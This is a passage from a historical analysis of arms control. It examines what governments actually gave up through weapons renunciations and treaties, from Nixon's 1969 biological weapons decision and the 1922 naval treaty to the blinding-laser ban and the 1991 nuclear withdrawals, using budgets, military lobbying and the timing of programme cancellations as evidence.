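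For fiscal 1972, the services proposed to spend only $14.6 million on defensive equipment, about a tenth of the Joint Chiefs' figure of $142 million a year. The figures probably differ because the Joint Chiefs were listing what they thought the forces needed, while each service had to fit its masks and alarms into the same budget as its ships, tanks and aircraft. If the United States had then signed a treaty banning new protective equipment, the Joint Chiefs could have claimed that it cost the country $142 million a year, but the services were preparing to spend only about $15 million.

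The request persisted after it failed to get funding. In February 1971 the covering memorandum to the NSC Under Secretaries Committee's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971) urged the Pentagon to remedy the deficiencies "as rapidly as feasible", but left any additional programmes to its own review process. When U. Alexis Johnson sent the president a later annual review on the committee's behalf, the Joint Chiefs still wanted better defences.

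An earlier request bears more directly on what Nixon gave up. In 1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs what an adequate chemical and biological capability would require. They estimated that the full range of weapons would cost about $4 billion. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, agreed that the weapons had great potential but told McNamara that the data for a satisfactory evaluation did not exist.

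A working group turned the $4 billion proposal into a detailed plan, and in September 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, ordered action on almost all of its biological recommendations. He left out two items: an air-delivered strategic weapon for use against people, and a device for spreading agents from tactical aircraft. The US Army history shows that his decision still greatly expanded the programme. But a historian who used the original proposal as a baseline would credit Nixon with giving up a strategic weapon that the Pentagon had declined to buy eight years earlier.

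In 1969, only the Joint Chiefs also favoured preparing for full-scale chemical retaliation. Kissinger's staff estimated in *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that this would cost at least $2 billion to $3 billion. Laird's office thought deterrence required much less, since an enemy could never be sure what the United States had. If Nixon had renounced chemical weapons as well, the Joint Chiefs' plan would have been a poor measure of what the United States gave up.

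### Cheap weapons can still be valuable

The main objection to using budgets this way is that a weapon may be worth much more than it costs. Low cost was one of the arguments in the November report for keeping lethal biological weapons, and the production plant and restocking together cost only $7.0 million a year. Similarly, a homeowner may pay a small premium to insure an expensive house, so the premium is a poor measure of how bad a fire would be.

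The purchases a government turns down are better evidence of how much it values a weapon. The United States had paid to develop the Sergeant warhead but had not produced it, and it had very few spray devices for an arsenal that depended mainly on aircraft. Officials had years to buy more biological weapons if they thought them a bargain, but they were cutting the research budget instead.

This is fairly strong evidence that the government did not much want an arsenal, but weaker evidence that it did not want a hedge against surprise. Such a hedge needs scientists, test results and a working plant, but very few finished weapons. The United States was paying for all of those until the renunciation.

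The plant was probably the largest loss, and the annual budget greatly understates it. The plant had cost about $90 million to build in the 1950s, though keeping it would not have recovered that money. The government decontaminated the facilities and gave them to the Food and Drug Administration, which turned them into a toxicology research centre. A later president who wanted to make biological weapons again would therefore have had to pay for a new plant or convert an existing one. The renunciation saved a few million dollars a year, but replacing the plant would have cost many times that.

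The weapons' low price may also have been a reason to renounce them, since poorer states could afford them too. Wright quotes Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, who argued in October 1969 that the spread of such weapons would reduce American power by eroding the country's advantage in nuclear and conventional forces. She thinks this may have been the decisive reason Nixon changed policy.

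If she is right, the small budget is consistent with two explanations. Officials may have spent little because the weapon was of little use to them, or they may have been glad to give up a weapon that worked, provided that poorer states also went without it. The secret policy review, which assessed the weapons poorly, is better evidence of which explanation is correct.

### When the budget is secret

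Historians can do this analysis for the United States because it eventually released the documents. The Soviet Union published a single figure for its defence spending each year, with no useful breakdown, and Western analysts regarded that figure as far too low. The CIA therefore made its own estimates by counting the forces and weapons it could identify, working out what each would cost to make and operate, and adding up the results.

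These estimates gave American officials a rough idea of how heavily military spending weighed on the Soviet economy, but even that was uncertain. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the military share of Soviet national output from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent, mainly because its analysts had learned that Soviet weapons cost more to make than they had assumed, not because they had found many new weapons. Someone who followed only the totals might have mistaken the revision for an enormous buildup.

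A worse problem with using the method to judge a renunciation was that analysts could put a price only on what they had already found. They knew a fair amount about Soviet chemical weapons, but not enough to cost the programme. The October 1969 draft contains a stockpile estimate that is missing from the released November report. Most of the intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union had between 175,000 and 275,000 tons of chemical agents, while a minority thought the evidence could not support any number. The agencies also could not identify the factories, and could only offer a long list of places where production might be possible.

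American officials knew even less about biological weapons. The drafters wrote in October 1969 that useful intelligence on Soviet production, weapons and stocks was "nonexistent", and the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group repeated the assessment a year later. In February 1971 the NSC Under Secretaries Committee asked for this intelligence to be given higher priority and called American information about Chinese capabilities negligible. An estimate of total Soviet military spending could not make up for the missing intelligence, because a biological programme the size of the American one would have been far too small to show up in a total that analysts could later revise by more than half.

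Budget evidence is least useful for weapons that are cheap and easy to hide. The 1969 report noted that some existing chemical and pharmaceutical plants could be adapted to make biological agents, and that even a state with a limited modern industrial base could acquire crude weapons. Such a state could pay for much of the work through its civilian industries, so its military budget might show almost nothing.

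## Lobbying by the armed services and the price of their consent

When a government proposes to give up a weapon, the service that operates it usually objects. Historians take such objections seriously because the service has tested the weapon, trained with it and planned how to use it. But the service also loses money and posts if the weapon is given up, so it has a reason to object even when the weapon is nearly useless. An objection alone is therefore fairly weak evidence of the weapon's value. Historians can learn more from which parts of a programme the service fought for and what it accepted in return for giving way.

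Consent is usually stronger evidence than objection. A service that gives up a weapon without objecting is acting against its own interests, which suggests that it didn't expect to need the weapon. This inference holds only if the service was consulted and had some chance of keeping the weapon.

### The Joint Chiefs in 1967 and 1969

The US Army Chemical Corps ran the biological weapons complex, including the laboratory at Fort Detrick and an open-air testing site at Dugway (Tucker and Mahan 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). The corps was a small branch with a lot to lose, but the army's leaders had a war to fight in Vietnam and many more important programmes to protect. Among the Joint Chiefs, the navy and air force had much less at stake than the army.

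Officials had been trying to agree on a policy for chemical and biological weapons since November 1963. The Pentagon and the State Department each circulated a draft, and in 1966 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added another. Fisher sent the agency's draft to the other departments for comment in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. The draft proposed that the United States keep its policy of not using lethal chemical or biological weapons first, but generally avoid making that policy binding by treaty. The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for their comments. None of these drafts led to an agreed policy.

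In December 1966 Hornig, President Johnson's science adviser, suggested in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Hornig)* that Johnson state at a press conference that the United States would not be the first to use biological weapons. The president's science committee thought it extremely unlikely that the country would ever want to use them first. Its members had not seen, and could not think of, a scenario in which the weapons' military value seemed significant. Defense Secretary McNamara and Under Secretary of State Katzenbach agreed that a clear statement would help the American position in public.

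The statement would not have required the services to give up any weapon, laboratory or post, but the Joint Chiefs objected, and Johnson did not make it. In February 1967 he received a petition from more than 5,000 scientists and physicians, including 127 members of the National Academy of Sciences, asking him to rule out starting chemical warfare too, but the policy did not change.

The Joint Chiefs blocked the statement in 1967, but less than three years later they could not stop Nixon from giving up the whole biological arsenal. General Earle Wheeler was their chairman both times. They had more to lose in 1969, so their success did not depend on how much was at stake for them.

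The main difference was probably political. The official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff describes the Johnson years as an unhappy period in which the Chiefs disagreed with McNamara on many issues, including the bombing of North Vietnam and the size of the nuclear force. Johnson had little reason to start another quarrel with them over one sentence at a press conference. In 1969, by contrast, the defense secretary himself wanted to end offensive work.

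Wheeler was badly outnumbered when the National Security Council met on 18 November 1969. The day before, State Department officials had advised Secretary of State William Rogers to support Laird's position, according to a memorandum published by Wampler. Kissinger and Laird had also discussed the meeting by telephone beforehand, according to the State Department. Wheeler put the Joint Chiefs' case for keeping an offensive biological programme, but then softened it by saying that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones.

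This remark is better evidence than the original objection, because services defend most of their programmes but rarely volunteer that one matters less to them than another. Wheeler did have a tactical reason to say it. The same meeting was deciding what would happen to chemical weapons, and he may have hoped to protect them by conceding biological weapons. But this explanation also implies that the chiefs would rather lose biological weapons than chemical ones. The remark doesn't show how much less they valued biological weapons, so it can't establish that they thought those weapons were worthless.

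### Why the army said so little

The armed forces made no public protest after Nixon's announcement, as James Ramsden, an army major, noted in *The Ban on Biological Weapons* (1971), a thesis for the army's staff college. But Ramsden also cites a newspaper report in which Laird acknowledged that he had to overcome opposition from the military chiefs. American officers are expected to support a president's decision in public once he has made it, so their silence after 25 November is almost no evidence of what they had thought before.

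The army's silence during the review also has a simple explanation. In The Journal of Military History (2009), David Goldman found that the army had been cut out of the review, although it ran the programmes under discussion. Laird had asked for the views of all interested offices, but this evidently did not give the army much of a say. Because the army was barely consulted, the lack of objections from it in the record does not show whether it valued the weapon.

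The army did have an indirect voice, because its chief of staff was one of the Joint Chiefs. The Joint Chiefs opposed the change, so the army's views may have reached the president through Wheeler. But their joint position can't show how strongly the army felt, because each chief had an incentive to support the others' weapons in the hope that they would support his.

Goldman found that many army leaders came to support Nixon's decisions. This is the best evidence that the army could do without biological weapons, but "came to support" could include officers who changed their minds only after the decisions were made. They may also have been glad to be rid of an embarrassment. Goldman argues that the army's mismanagement was a key reason the programmes ended, and by 1969 the sheep deaths near Dugway and other accidents had brought the army much bad publicity. An army leader could have believed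 that the weapons worked but were not worth the trouble.

The later treatment of the Chemical Corps suggests that army leaders didn't value the branch highly. In January 1973 the army announced that it would dissolve the corps. It reversed the decision later in the decade, after the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 had drawn attention to how well the Soviet Union equipped its allies for chemical warfare. The leaders' willingness to abolish the branch makes it more believable that they had accepted the loss of its biological work without much regret.

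Specialists who had served in the corps could see things differently. Albert Mauroni, a former army chemical officer, argues in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014), published 45 years after Nixon gave up biological weapons, that chemical and biological weapons had a place in Cold War strategy because they provided a buffer between conventional and nuclear war and helped American forces facing larger armies. He may be right about chemical weapons, which could have affected a battle quickly. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, which acted much more slowly.

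### What a side payment measures

Governments can sometimes secure a service's or laboratory's consent to a renunciation by giving it a side payment, such as a new weapons programme or a larger research budget. Because a side payment often has a price, it seems to give historians a figure they otherwise lack for how much the service thought it was losing.

If a service can block a ban and freely accepts $100 million to let it through, it presumably values its loss at no more than $100 million. But few services can be sure of blocking anything. Suppose the ban would cost a service an amount *L*, and the government offers a payment *P* for its support. If the service refuses, it gets no payment, and the ban goes ahead anyway with probability *q*. Its expected loss is *qL* if it refuses and *L* − *P* if it accepts. It should therefore accept when

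*P* ≥ (1 − *q*)*L*.

If a ban would cost an armed service $100 million and the service is certain it can block the ban, it should hold out for at least $100 million. If the ban has an 80 percent chance of passing despite the service's objections, the service should settle for $20 million. If the ban is certain to pass, the service should accept whatever it is offered. A small payment may therefore mean that the service lost little, or that it was too weak to demand more.

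A large payment is ambiguous too. A president who badly wants a treaty may pay a strong service far more than it is losing, because he needs its support. The payment then reflects how much the treaty was worth to him.

Historians can't observe *q*, but they can estimate it roughly from how a renunciation is approved. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and senators listen carefully to generals, so a few sceptical officers can badly hurt its chances. Nixon needed no vote to end the biological programme, so he had little need to offer the Joint Chiefs anything for their consent. The lack of a large concession in 1969 is therefore poor evidence that they were losing little. They did get the exception for the offensive research that defence required, and slightly more money for defence against biological agents, but it isn't clear that either was meant to win them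 over.

The service may also gain from a treaty that binds a rival. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer points out that successful agreements have often served several purposes at once, so people with quite different aims can support them. An admiral who dislikes a limit on his own submarines may accept it to get a limit on the other side's. His demands in return would then reflect his loss minus that gain. The renunciation of 1969 was unilateral, so it brought no such gain.

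### The test bans and SALT I

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs had serious doubts about the treaty and supported it on the condition that the government accept four safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing at short notice, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. President Kennedy gave the Senate assurances along these lines, and it approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

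The safeguards promised a level of effort, not a fixed sum, so they don't measure how much the chiefs gave up, but they do show what the chiefs cared about. The United States carried out roughly 700 more nuclear tests after the treaty, all underground. The chiefs lost some kinds of test, including those that measured the effects of explosions in the open air, but weapon designers could continue most of their work. The safeguard on underground testing therefore reduced the loss rather than compensating for it. General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff, told senators that he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already signed it, so his consent is weak evidence that he thought the safeguards were adequate compensation.

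Money played a larger part in SALT I. The Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on continued modernisation of the strategic forces, vigorous research and good intelligence on Soviet compliance. Laird went further and told Congress he could not support the agreements unless it also funded new strategic weapons. The most important of these was the Trident missile submarine, for which the administration requested about $940 million in fiscal 1973. Laird also asked for $20 million to start work on a submarine-launched nuclear cruise missile, a type of weapon SALT I did not limit.

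A side payment, like a renunciation, should be judged against what would have happened anyway, so the price of the chiefs' consent includes only money that the service would not otherwise have received. The administration had asked for the Trident money in January 1972, four months before Nixon signed the agreements, and the navy wanted new submarines with or without a treaty. What the navy gained was probably the money to build the submarines sooner than planned, and perhaps some protection against cuts by Congress. The cruise missile is a clearer example because Laird asked for the money after the agreements. But $20 million was only a first instalment, and the government also had reasons to want the missile as a bargaining chip for the next round of talks.

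The United States gave up almost nothing in the freeze on missile launchers, yet the Joint Chiefs obtained firm backing for expensive new programmes. They seem to have gained more than they lost, at least on offensive weapons, because Nixon needed their testimony.

The US government had to satisfy the weapons laboratories as well as the armed forces before it could agree to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. During the negotiations, the Pentagon wanted to keep the right to conduct small tests with yields of up to a few hundred tons of TNT. President Clinton decided against this in August 1995. In return, he promised a programme called stockpile stewardship, in which scientists would use supercomputers, lasers and experiments without a nuclear explosion to check that ageing warheads still worked. He also promised to consider withdrawing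 from the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for an essential type of warhead. The administration planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on stewardship for ten years.

The $45 billion includes the cost of a policy that was already in place, so the part that bought support for the treaty by paying for the right to conduct a few small tests must be a good deal smaller. The United States had carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992, and Congress had tightly limited further testing. The laboratories would have needed some way to maintain warheads without tests even if there had been no treaty.

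Later events support this reading. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48, but the government kept funding the laboratories' stewardship work and did not resume testing. If the money had been purely a reward for consent, Congress would have had a good reason to withdraw it once the treaty failed.

### When the services won

The United States refused to join the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, largely because its armed forces objected. President Clinton had called for a worldwide ban and wanted to sign. In July 1997 the six Joint Chiefs and ten senior commanders, all four-star officers, wrote to Congress to oppose a bill that would have stopped new American deployments of the mines. This became known as the "64-star letter".

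At the final negotiations in Oslo that September, American diplomats asked for an exception for Korea, where mines helped to defend the border with the North. They also wanted to keep the anti-personnel mines that American forces scattered among anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing them. The other governments refused, and Clinton announced that the United States would not sign the treaty. In December, 122 states signed it.

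The details of these demands are more revealing than the refusal. In May 1996 Clinton had announced that American forces would stop using long-lived mines, which can kill civilians decades after a war, except in Korea and for training. The services accepted that restriction but fought to keep using mines in Korea and to keep the mixed systems, which suggests that they had real plans for these and less use for the rest.

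Still, their judgement may have been wrong. In April 1996 fifteen retired senior officers, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, published an open letter supporting a ban. Retired officers know the weapon but no longer have a budget to protect, so disagreement between them and serving officers may indicate how much of an objection comes from institutional interest. The comparison is imperfect because campaigners had sought out officers who agreed with them. But Congress's audit office gave the retired officers' view some support in 2002, when it reported that American forces had used about 117,000 mines in the Gulf War and that the Pentagon could produce no evidence that they had affected the enemy.

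The American refusal suggests that many of the states that did sign gave up less than the United States would have. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas also stayed out. They have large armies, tense borders or both, and their forces had more use for mines than most. If the governments with the most to lose refuse to sign, the average loss among those that do sign will be small. Some signatories also had a powerful ally that was keeping its own mines, which may have made the decision easier.

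An army may object to a mine ban and lose, so a state's signature on the treaty doesn't prove that its army had no use for mines. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, stayed out of the treaty in 1997 because its army relied on mines. In 2004 the government decided that it would join in 2012, and promised the armed forces about €200 million in extra money to replace the mines. (Finland has since left the treaty.) The army could delay the ban but probably could not stop it, so its loss may well have been greater than the sum it accepted.

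## Timing: programmes cancelled before, during and after agreement

Officers and officials often have a motive to exaggerate or play down a weapon's value. The date a programme stopped is harder to misrepresent, so historians compare it with the dates when talks began and when the government committed itself. If a government ended a programme before any talks because the weapon was too heavy or too expensive, it probably gave up nothing by accepting a later ban. If it was still paying for the programme when it signed, and stopped work the same week, it probably did give something up.

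This test can go wrong when a government drops a weapon because it expects a ban. Few finance ministries will pay for a factory that a treaty may close within two years, and a military service that expects the ban may not request the money. The programme then ends before anyone signs, and the records may give an ordinary reason, such as saving money. A baseline taken at signing leaves out this loss, as may have happened with the Soviet SS-9 missiles.

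A government may start a programme, or keep one alive, as a bargaining chip. Cancelling it then looks like a sacrifice, although the government never meant to have the weapon. Pure bargaining chips are probably rare, because a programme that nobody wants makes a poor threat. In a 2021 paper for CSBA, a Washington think tank, the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman argued that paying for new missiles, submarines and bombers gives a country leverage in later negotiations, but he also wanted the weapons for their own sake. To judge whether a programme was a bargaining chip, historians can check whether the armed forces were preparing to use the weapon and whether the programme began before anyone proposed talks.

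Sometimes the date fits either explanation. The United States stopped producing biological agents in August 1969, pending the policy review that Kissinger had ordered in May. The plant could have started up again if the Joint Chiefs had won the argument, so Nixon may have given up future production when he renounced the weapons three months after the halt. But the halt might also suggest that he gave up no production, since a government that depended on these weapons would probably have kept making them while its officials deliberated.

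### The battleships of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty limited capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). These ships take years to build, and shipyards record their progress, so researchers can see exactly what work the treaty interrupted.

In August 1916 Congress authorised a large naval programme that included ten battleships and six battle cruisers. By November 1921 the shipyards had finished one battleship, and the government had spent more than $330 million on the other fifteen ships. On 12 November Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap all fifteen, along with fifteen old battleships. In return, he wanted Britain to abandon four large ships it had not yet laid down, and Japan to abandon seven ships it had begun or gathered material for and eight more that existed only as plans. The figures are in Harding and Hughes's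 *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921).

The final terms were slightly looser. Japan insisted on keeping the battleship *Mutsu*, which it had hurried to finish, so the United States completed two of its fifteen ships and Britain built two new ones. The United States gave up the other thirteen, although it turned two of the battle cruisers into aircraft carriers. The five powers signed on 6 February 1922. Two days later, work stopped on the battleship *Washington*, which was 75.9 percent complete, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47)*.

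The $330 million was already spent, so the United States lost the value of the finished ships minus the cost of completing them. This loss was greatest for ships like the *Washington*, which was about three-quarters built. In Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian John Maurer estimates that the three most advanced battleships might have been ready within 18 months. He assumes that a year's work would have added 20 to 25 percentage points, enough to bring five more battleships and two battle cruisers past the halfway mark, so these seven were already at least a quarter built. The fifteen old battleships were a much smaller sacrifice, since the navy would soon have had to replace them.

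### Would Congress have paid?

All this assumes that Congress would have kept paying, which the political scientist Bruce Berkowitz doubts. He argues that domestic politics ruled out heavy naval spending in all three countries, so the treaty may have been "irrelevant". If he is right, the shipyards would have stopped work even without the treaty.

However, Congress had not cut off the 1916 programme when Hughes made his offer, though many members were looking for a way out of it. In February 1921 the House of Representatives defeated an amendment that would have withheld money for the ships until Warren Harding, the president-elect, called a disarmament conference. It then passed the naval bill with the money included, as Press Association's *Naval Armaments* reported at the time. That summer Congress approved another year of construction, but the same act asked the president to invite Britain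 and Japan to talks.

Harding seems to have thought so too. According to the diary of Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, which Maurer quotes, the president felt "very strongly" in October 1921 about building the six battle cruisers. He also wanted to open the conference with an offer generous enough that Congress would support his naval plans if another power refused it. Lodge did not believe for a moment that Britain or Japan would accept.

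This evidence supports both sides. Harding wanted the ships, so he was not simply using the treaty to get rid of a burden. But if he had been sure of the votes in Congress, he would hardly have needed a foreign refusal to win them. Without a treaty, Congress would most likely have paid to finish the *Washington*, which was nearly done, and perhaps some of the other battleships. The battle cruisers are more doubtful, because most of the money they required had not yet been spent.

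Congress's later behaviour gives Berkowitz some support, since the United States did not build its navy up to the treaty's limits. Edelman makes this point in his CSBA paper but adds that the negotiations themselves encouraged the neglect. If so, low spending after 1922 is weak evidence of what Congress would have done without a treaty.

### Lever, expectation and breach

The 1916 programme was partly a bargaining lever, but the navy also had a military use for the ships. President Woodrow Wilson wanted the programme to strengthen his bargaining position with Britain and help bring it into the League of Nations. According to *The Boldness of Charles Evans Hughes* in The National Interest, Harding at first favoured a major build-up to gain an advantage before any conference met. But Congress had authorised the ships five years before the conference, and the navy's plan for a war with Japan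 required the battle fleet to advance across the Pacific with considerable superiority in strength. The navy's General Board still wanted to finish the programme as part of any agreement.

Hardly anyone expected cuts on the scale Hughes proposed. Admiral Beatty, the head of the British navy, thought no one could expect even a well-meaning American government to abandon ships already under construction. The British were preparing to build eight to twelve new capital ships. Japanese naval leaders had considered a freeze, but they also drew up plans for smaller versions of their programme of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. Because the navies expected a treaty that let them keep building, they had little reason to cancel ships early, so the stoppages of 1922 are better evidence than most.

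Britain is a partial exception. After the First World War it cancelled three large battle cruisers, partly in the hope that the United States would slow its own programme. The Americans kept building, and by the winter of 1920–21 the British government had reluctantly decided to compete. A historian who used 1919 as the baseline would think that Britain gave up almost nothing in the treaty. By 1921 Britain had planned new ships and spent some money on them, but it had not laid down any of the four that Hughes named.

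Japan's loss is harder to judge. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had already signalled that Japan could do without the full programme. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, moderates feared the economic burden, and Katō saw that mutual limits would also reduce the threat from the American fleet. Japan might well have dropped the eight ships that existed only as plans anyway. It was less likely to have dropped the battleships *Tosa* and *Kaga*, which it was due to finish in 1922.

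Maurer points out that the treaty also went against a common pattern in arms control, in which governments scrap old weapons and protect new ones. The naval powers kept many older battleships and gave up most of the modern ones. Beatty objected to this because he wanted ships that reflected the lessons of the war. A government trying to look generous while giving up little would have offered only its old ships.

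Later breaches of the treaty do not change this picture much. British officials complained that the United States was modernising its battleships in ways the treaty did not permit. The treaty also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains, and Japan and Italy built cruisers over that limit. These breaches show that governments wanted more than the treaty allowed, so its limits did restrain them, though somewhat less in practice than on paper. But none of the powers secretly finished the capital ships it had agreed to scrap.

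Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936, and began building the battleship *Yamato* in 1937. Japan withdrew from the treaty rather than violating it. Its later building is weak evidence of what it had given up in 1922, because the government that accepted the treaty was trying to cooperate with Britain and the United States, while the governments of the later 1930s were expanding into China. As with the Soviet baselines for START, the estimate has to be based on what the government that signed would have built without the treaty.

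### Blinding lasers and the five weeks before the ban

On 13 October 1995 a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, as Doswald-Beck describes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). Since the 1970s the United States had been developing lasers that could blind. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (May 1995) identified ten American programmes, many of them secret. The military described them as weapons against gunsights, binoculars and sensors. But binoculars concentrate a laser beam on the eye behind them, so such a weapon could also blind the person looking through the binoculars.

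Most of the programmes had already stalled or ended. The table gives six of the ten.

| Programme | By the end of August 1995 | From September 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameo Bluejay, for helicopters | Ended in 1989 after technical problems | No known revival |
| Coronet Prince, for aircraft | Ended in 1990 or 1991 for lack of money | Results had passed to secret follow-on work |
| Perseus, a rifle grenade | Officially ended in 1992, though its laboratory still sought funding | Unclear |
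| Saber 203, for a grenade launcher | Prototypes but no funding | Apparently adapted to dazzle |
| Stingray, for armoured vehicles | Two working prototypes; no money requested for fiscal 1996 | Army used it only to detect optics |
| Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), for a rifle | Production contract signed on 31 August | Ended on 5 October; a detection device followed |

The programmes that ended before 1993 probably lost very little because of the ban. The recorded reasons suggest that they were not cancelled in anticipation of it, although the International Committee of the Red Cross was holding expert meetings on blinding weapons from 1989 to 1991. In Haystead's *Optical warfare* (1997), the manager responsible for Coronet Prince attributes its end to budget cuts and denies that rules on eye safety ever influenced it. The United States also opposed a ban until September 1995, so officials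 had little reason to plan for one. Political sensitivity did play some part, as Human Rights Watch found that it had hindered deployment and driven some of the work into secret programmes.

The army wanted about 2,500 LCMS laser weapons. In June 1995 it decided to buy 50, plus 25 low-powered versions for training, and on 31 August it signed a $16.8 million contract with the manufacturer, Lockheed Sanders. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry announced a policy against lasers designed to blind "unenhanced vision", meaning eyes that are not looking through an optical instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) concluded that the wording seemed intended to protect LCMS and the other existing programmes.

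The Vienna conference opened on 25 September. On 5 October the deputy defense secretary, John White, ordered the army to stop LCMS, and the army complied "reluctantly", according to the Roanoke Times' *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995). The Pentagon disclosed the order on 12 October, one day before the conference adopted the protocol.

A Pentagon spokesman said that the weapon had little real value and that its pack was too heavy for a soldier to carry anything else. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* attributed the decision to protests from human rights groups. The weight may well have been a problem, but it cannot explain the timing of the cancellation. Soldiers had complained about the weight during field tests in the summer of 1994, and the army still signed the production contract a year later. Between 31 August and 5 October, the main things that changed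 were Perry's policy and the opening of the conference. An army official later told Haystead that scrutiny from opponents of laser weapons had led to the cancellation.

The protocol may not have required the cancellation of LCMS. Army lawyers had argued in 1994 that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not cover LCMS, because its main purpose was to disrupt optical devices. The protocol also prohibits the use and transfer of blinding lasers, but not research on them. The campaign for the ban probably led to both the protocol and the cancellation. If so, the same public pressure would have led the army to lose LCMS even if the United States had stayed out of the protocol.

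The loss was also smaller than the army's request suggests. The government had spent $23 million on LCMS and planned to spend another $17 million, whereas buying all 2,500 would have cost $275 million. The Pentagon had not yet approved that purchase and planned another review for early 1997. Similar weapons had a poor record, since the United States had spent an estimated $400 million or more on such lasers without fully fielding any.

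Much of the remaining money seems to have stayed with the same company. By March 1997 Lockheed Sanders was working on the Target Location Observation System, which used a weaker laser to find enemy optics. Its budget was $16.8 million, the same value as the LCMS contract, and it was to produce 249 devices. The army had apparently converted the contract to a system that could still detect a gunsight but could no longer attack the person behind it. The project leader said there were no plans to restore the ability to attack.

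Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs Blinding Laser Weapon Ban Becomes International Law* (1998) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding lasers since 1995, but warned that others, apparently including Saber 203 and the successor to LCMS, were being modified as dazzlers. These are meant to impair sight only temporarily. Some experts doubted that a laser could do that without sometimes causing permanent damage. If they were right, the United States gave up less than the cancellations suggest.

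### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union made large nuclear cuts in the autumn of 1991 without negotiating a treaty. Each government announced its own measures and hoped the other would match them. The relevant dates are therefore the dates of the announcements.

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow Gorbachev, and American officials began to worry about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from ships and end several programmes. Gorbachev answered with similar measures on 5 October. The weapons on Bush's list were in very different positions:

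| American weapon | Position before the announcement | What Bush decided |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and Lance short-range missiles | In service, but Bush had cancelled Lance's successor and new shells for Europe in May 1990 | Destroy the warheads |
| Minuteman II long-range missiles | Due for retirement under START, signed in July 1991 | Take them off alert at once |
| Peacekeeper missile on railway cars | Funding for development but not deployment | End the programme |
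| Nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines | In service | Bring them ashore |
| New short-range missile for bombers | In funded development, with technical delays | Cancel it |

The army's weapons had lost most of their purpose. A Lance missile could fly only about 80 miles. By the summer of 1991 Germany had reunified and the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved, so a missile fired from western Germany would have landed on German soil or in a country that was no longer an enemy. Bush had already decided not to replace Lance. Destroying the warheads gave up remaining years of service that the government had little use for. The Minuteman decision gave up even less, because it mostly brought forward a retirement that was already planned.

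The navy's cruise missiles are better evidence of a real concession. Since 1989 the navy had been retiring some older nuclear weapons without replacing them, but these missiles were fairly new, and American negotiators had refused to let START limit them. Two months after signing START, Bush took them off ships and submarines. However, the United States kept many of them in storage for about two decades, so it gave up routine deployment but could still return them to sea.

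The bomber missile comes closest to a funded plan that the initiative ended, but a later budget might have ended it anyway. The missile was behind schedule, the defence budget was shrinking, and the Soviet threat that justified it was fading. In January 1992 Bush announced further cuts, including a reduction in the planned number of B-2 bombers from 75 to 20. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Congress had been resisting the larger purchase for some time, so those cuts are poor evidence of what the United States gave up in the exchange with Gorbachev.

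Bush made his September announcement before he had any promise from Gorbachev, which suggests that he could accept most of the losses even if Moscow did nothing. But he was also trying to persuade the Soviet government to gather up its warheads while it still could, so he may have included some weapons he would otherwise have kept, much as Britain had stopped building battle cruisers after the First World War in the hope of an American response.

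The Soviet side is harder to assess because its plans for these weapons remain largely secret. Soviet forces were already leaving Eastern Europe and taking their warheads with them, so some of the withdrawals would have happened anyway. Soviet officials had also sought limits on naval nuclear weapons for years, and the American withdrawal from ships gave them part of what they wanted. Gorbachev replied in eight days, far too quickly for a policy review like Nixon's. His planners may already have prepared similar cuts, in which case much of the restraint was probably already planned. Or he may have acted before the armed forces could object, in which case we can infer little from the speed of his reply about how much they lost.

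## Later conduct: cheating, substitution and withdrawal

A government that has renounced a weapon can keep working on it in secret, switch to something the renunciation doesn't cover, or leave the treaty. Each option has drawbacks or risks, so a government that takes one probably wanted what it had given up. Similarly, the oversized Japanese and Italian cruisers suggested that the naval treaty was holding those countries back. Compliance is less informative, since a state may comply whether or not it lost anything.

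### The Soviet programme after 1972

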